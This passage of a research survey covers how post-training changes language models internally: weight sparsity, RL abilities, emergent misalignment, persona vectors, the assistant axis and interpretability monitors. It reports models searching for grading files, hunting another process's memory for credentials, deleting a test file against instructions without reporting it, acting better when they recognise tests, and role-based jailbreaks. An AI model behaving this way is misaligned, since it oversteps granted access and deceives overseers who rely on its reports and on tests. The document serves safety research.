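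Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the changes are sparse because the model is trained on text close to what it would write anyway. They found similarly sparse changes after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers, which is how the third copy in the ideal experiment is trained. This suggests that the source of the text matters more than whether training uses a reward.

Others attribute much of this sparsity to rounding. Models usually compute with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. A change to a weight $w$ alters its rounded value only if it exceeds roughly $|w|/256$.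 For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is 0.000078. A typical RL step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model under five RL set-ups, where the sparsity appeared only when the weights were converted to bfloat16.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small steps in a consistent direction add up and eventually appear in the rounded weights. They found that five RL runs on different data, all starting from the same model, changed many of the same weights. In a middle layer, the overlap between runs was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 by chance. They propose that the pre-trained model's geometry steers RL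 towards certain weights and that rounding hides the small changes elsewhere.

They also replaced Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance, which ignores any difference up to 0.00001, with one that scales with the size of the weight. RL still left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%). But when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate of RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. The low learning rates typical of RL therefore explain part of the sparsity, and they may also explain part of the difference in latents that Shi and colleagues found.

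Interpretability tools built for the original model may stop working even if reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights. If a fifth of the weights in every matrix change, every activation can change too.

### Does reinforcement learning elicit abilities or create them?

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Hu and colleagues describe the best-known result, in which RL-trained models do better with one attempt but their base models catch up when $k$ is large, which suggests that the base models could already produce the solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes a study in which RL materially affected fewer than 3% of token positions. The token RL promoted was always among the base model's five most likely.

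That leaves more room for new abilities than it seems to. Suppose a solution has 20 points where the model must choose correctly, and it does so half the time at each. It would get the whole solution right with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so even 1,000 attempts would almost never produce it. If training raises the probability at each point to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time, without learning any choice it couldn't already make.

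In two experiments, RL enabled models to solve problems beyond the starting model's abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a formal grammar and controlled everything the model saw in pre-training. The pre-trained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model could solve them within 16. RL first strengthened the individual rules and then combined them into shortcuts. In *h1* (2025), a model trained with RL on a curriculum of problems that chain several steps together beat the starting model on longer, unseen chains, even when each had 128 attempts. A model trained with RL on ordinary school problems solved only problems the starting model could also solve. Hu and colleagues likewise report that RL extends a model's abilities mainly when earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

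These experiments measure correct answers, and there is little evidence about what changed inside the models. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two from long runs on varied tasks had kept 36% to 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for the other three. Longer training evidently changes more weights, but that would be true whether or not it created anything new. Minder and colleagues applied a BatchTopK crosscoder to a reasoning model of the same size and found no new features after further RL, though crosscoders are biased towards shared latents and could have missed them.

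The feature-level studies above can't settle the question, because they use small models and short runs. Shi and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, and most of the Fixed-SAE Track results come from 600 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A better test would apply a fixed dictionary to a run that clearly enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The formal grammar would suit this test because the researchers know every basic rule. They could check whether a shortcut gets its own latent or appears as the old rules' latents active together.

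## Tracing changes of character and tracking them through training

Training on mathematics problems is meant to improve one skill, so researchers know roughly where to look for its effects. But post-training can also unintentionally change how a model behaves on every subject, for instance by making it more flattering or hostile. The developer then needs to find out what changed inside the model, preferably while training is still running.

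### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programming answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. For each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked how to make money quickly, a copy of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously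 wrong advice.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded it for bad answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents, because rewards carry little information. Some of the reasoning models wrote about taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

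### Finding the latents responsible

To look for such a representation, they trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pre-training documents. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active per token. They applied it without retraining to the chat model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's value over the tokens.
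2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o. For the 40 that cause the most misalignment, find the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten with the strongest effect.
4. Subtract these ten directions in the misaligned models, and read the texts on which the latents are most active.

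The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by increase. In pre-training documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors.

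Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice strengthens the toxic persona latent. Steering the original model with the latent's direction lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore make bad advice more probable by strengthening a direction that already exists, which also strengthens the character's other traits.

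This is good evidence that a base model's dictionary can remain useful after chat training and further fine-tuning, because one of its directions controls the new behaviour. But all the candidates came from the base dictionary, so the method could not have found a new direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

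### Early warning and repair

The increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, partly because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. But the latent also rose in models trained on subtly wrong health advice, which the researchers had not used to rank the latents.

They then trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The latent had already risen at 5%, where the misalignment score was still 0%, so it is more sensitive than the behavioural test. But each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the latent would rise before the behaviour changed within a single training run.

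The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests. By contrast, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written datasets, though some of these models occasionally gave misaligned answers. Those models were also less coherent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their misaligned answers have a different cause.

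Training on a small amount of good data reversed most of the misalignment. Training the insecure-code model on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% within 35 steps of four examples each, and training it on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. Some behaviours in a broader set of tests had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. In the model repaired with health advice, the toxic persona latent also stayed above its original level, and that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from another subject seems to suppress the broad effect without fully undoing the original training.

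### Persona vectors

A persona vector is built from a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", unlike an SAE latent. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for instruction-tuned models. The model answers questions under instructions that either bring out or suppress the trait. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two groups of remaining answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors as a way to monitor traits and possibly to correct unwanted shifts after fine-tuning.

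Base models aren't trained to follow such instructions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do with a lost wallet. They repeated this for four traits at 17 checkpoints of the base model OLMo-3 7B. Vectors that could steer the model existed after 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the text the model produced before then was not good enough to extract them.

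Vectors from pre-training also steered the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Even very early vectors worked, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors. Supervised fine-tuning mainly weakened the effect of the "impolite" vector, and DPO weakened the effects of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors. In a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

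Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Their main test compares answers steered with the base model's vector to unsteered answers, not to answers steered with a vector from the tuned model. It shows that the base direction still works after post-training, but not how much of the trait now lies outside that direction. Refusal directions had the same problem. The behavior that a trait's name covers can also change during training. Among the answers used to build the "evil" vector, sadism became more common early in pre-training, so vectors from two checkpoints may not measure quite the same thing.

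### The assistant axis

A developer who doesn't know which trait will change could instead measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. They averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the mean of those role averages.

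To see whether base models represent roles similarly, Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 27B chat model's answers through its base model. The main directions along which the roles differed were nearly identical in the two models, though some of the agreement may arise because both read the same text. Steering gave more direct evidence. When the chat models' axis was added to the Gemma and Llama base models, they completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals more often, and with religious purposes less often. The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training, and Lu and colleagues think it became associated with being an AI later.

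A model's position on the axis partly predicts harmful answers. The researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, measured the activations, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Activations near the assistant end rarely led to harmful answers, but many roles far from it are also harmless, which limits how much position can predict. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon gave many harmful answers.

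The axis can also limit drift. Activation capping sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the activation's component along the axis $v$, scaled to length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0).$$

If $\tau$ is 3 and the component is 1, the update adds $2v$ and raises the component to 3. A component of 5 does not change. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues used results on these tests to choose the layers and the cap, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so many would still succeed with it.

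These experiments tracked drift within conversations. The model drifted most when users discussed emotional problems or asked about its own nature. A developer could measure training checkpoints on the same axis. But the probes for harmful prompts used fixed thresholds that stopped working after model updates, and a cap could fail in the same way.

### Monitoring seven traits during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether trait directions can detect emergent misalignment as it develops. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and computed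 how far the average activation had moved along each direction $d_t$:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t.$$

Here $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$ and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. The researchers then fitted a regression model to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, using checkpoints from four datasets, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217.

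| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main direction of change in the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The top row comes from the best of three regression methods. The simplest method, using the same seven numbers, missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The SAE result is only weak evidence against OpenAI's approach, because Nghiem and colleagues fed their SAE the average change in activation, while Wang and colleagues encoded each model's activations separately and then compared the latents.

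The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is letting a developer run the expensive behavioural tests only when there is an alarm.

It does detect more than the amount of change. The researchers trained the models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the trait scores 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

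A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead. The version that did best in the main test missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. It also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not reliably fix this.

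### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, describe how these methods work in practice. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active latents stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

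The researchers used scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Several of the latents that strengthened most on these tests represented fake or fictional content. For one set of scenarios, they measured the latents only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. But these scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise this kind of scenario more than tests in general.

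On 100 such scenarios, the final model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested. The researchers then subtracted directions related to tests or fiction, taken from ten SAE latents and four pairs of contrasting prompts. Subtracting some of these directions raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%, though most gave 5% or less. Subtracting random latents never caused misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the newer model's better behaviour. In the earlier snapshot, the latents only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned, so the differences between answers must depend more on other causes.

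Anthropic later repeated the subtraction on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model cooperated more with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Self-reflection and emotion concepts

One latent that weakened during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training represented mystical and often harmful AI personas, and Anthropic takes its weakening as a sign of a real improvement in alignment. On questions about the model's opinions, the latent that weakened most represented an AI reflecting on itself, so post-training may have made the model less inclined to give reflective answers about itself. This complicates the use of a model's introspective reports, because a change in what it says about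 itself might come from learning a different way of talking. The weakened latent alone isn't enough to tell whether anything else changed.

Emotion concepts may also carry over from pre-training. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to represent emotions because this helps it predict what people write, and that the assistant character may later draw on these representations. Researchers extract an emotion vector by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. On the same text, most emotion vectors were about equally active in Claude Mythos Preview and its base model, but persona vectors for rigour, such as "cautious" and "analytical", were more active in the final model.

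Some of these vectors had unexpected effects. Steering an earlier version towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor that treated negative emotion as the main warning sign could therefore miss some of the most destructive behaviour.

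*Emotion Probes*, a digest of the system card, reports, based on 450 questions, that Claude Mythos Preview represented its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### Watching reinforcement learning in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions that researchers used contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant SAE latents for Claude Opus 4.6, but it does not name the snapshot they used. Anthropic automated this step for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and a pipeline found latents for them. The SAE came from a post-training snapshot and read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

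Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a latent's highest value reached the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts so that researchers could discard harmless cases, such as fiction about deception. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files with the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead while a latent for guilt and shame was active. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems found this way but never used the latents' values as a training signal. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many problems the monitoring missed.

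An increase in a latent's activation doesn't always mean more misbehaviour. In one transcript, the model searched another process's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting an "unsafe and risky code" latent made it do the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of the same latent also made the search less frequent, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its badness, so a strong activation can trigger a refusal.

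### One set of latents per turn

Reviewing transcripts with an ordinary SAE is slow because the SAE produces a separate list of latents for every token. With 64 active latents per token, a 500-token answer gives 32,000 values to interpret, many of them about syntax or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson instead average the residual stream over a whole turn and train an SAE on these averages, which would leave 64 active latents for the whole turn.

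They trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using real chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent represented incorrect answers to number puzzles. A Claude model judged the turn-averaged latents to be the more complete description 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones.

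Averaging can hide brief events. A direction with a strength of 10 on five tokens and zero on the other 495 has an average strength of 0.1. The researchers present these as preliminary results from one tuned model. The researchers did not test whether a turn-averaged SAE still works after further training, which a developer would need to know before using one to compare checkpoints.

### How these methods can miss a change

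OpenAI's search began with questions known to bring out misaligned answers. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked the latents on examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Two of the ten latents they had first identified fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't know about the misalignment could have found the main latents by reading the list, but would have had no way to test which ones mattered, because the steering step involves scoring answers for a behaviour the auditor must already know about.

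Hindsight can also affect how researchers read the list. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top ten included latents for fake content alongside latents for JavaScript, document formatting and fragments of words. Researchers already interested in test awareness would naturally pick out the fake-content latents.

A fixed dictionary or list of traits can also lack the relevant concept. During one task, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files, and didn't mention this in its report. Descriptions of its activations, written by a tool trained from an earlier version of the model, mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed no latent for awareness of a grader, and Anthropic suspects the SAE was too small to have learned one. Similarly, no latents for deception stood out among the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic cautions that this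 doesn't rule deception out.

A latent's effect may change during training, even if its label is accurate. In Claude Mythos Preview, the effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and Anthropic found no clear link between those effects and how much the latents' activity had shifted. Searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour sometimes explained that behaviour better. A developer who uses a latent to monitor training should therefore repeat the steering tests at later checkpoints.
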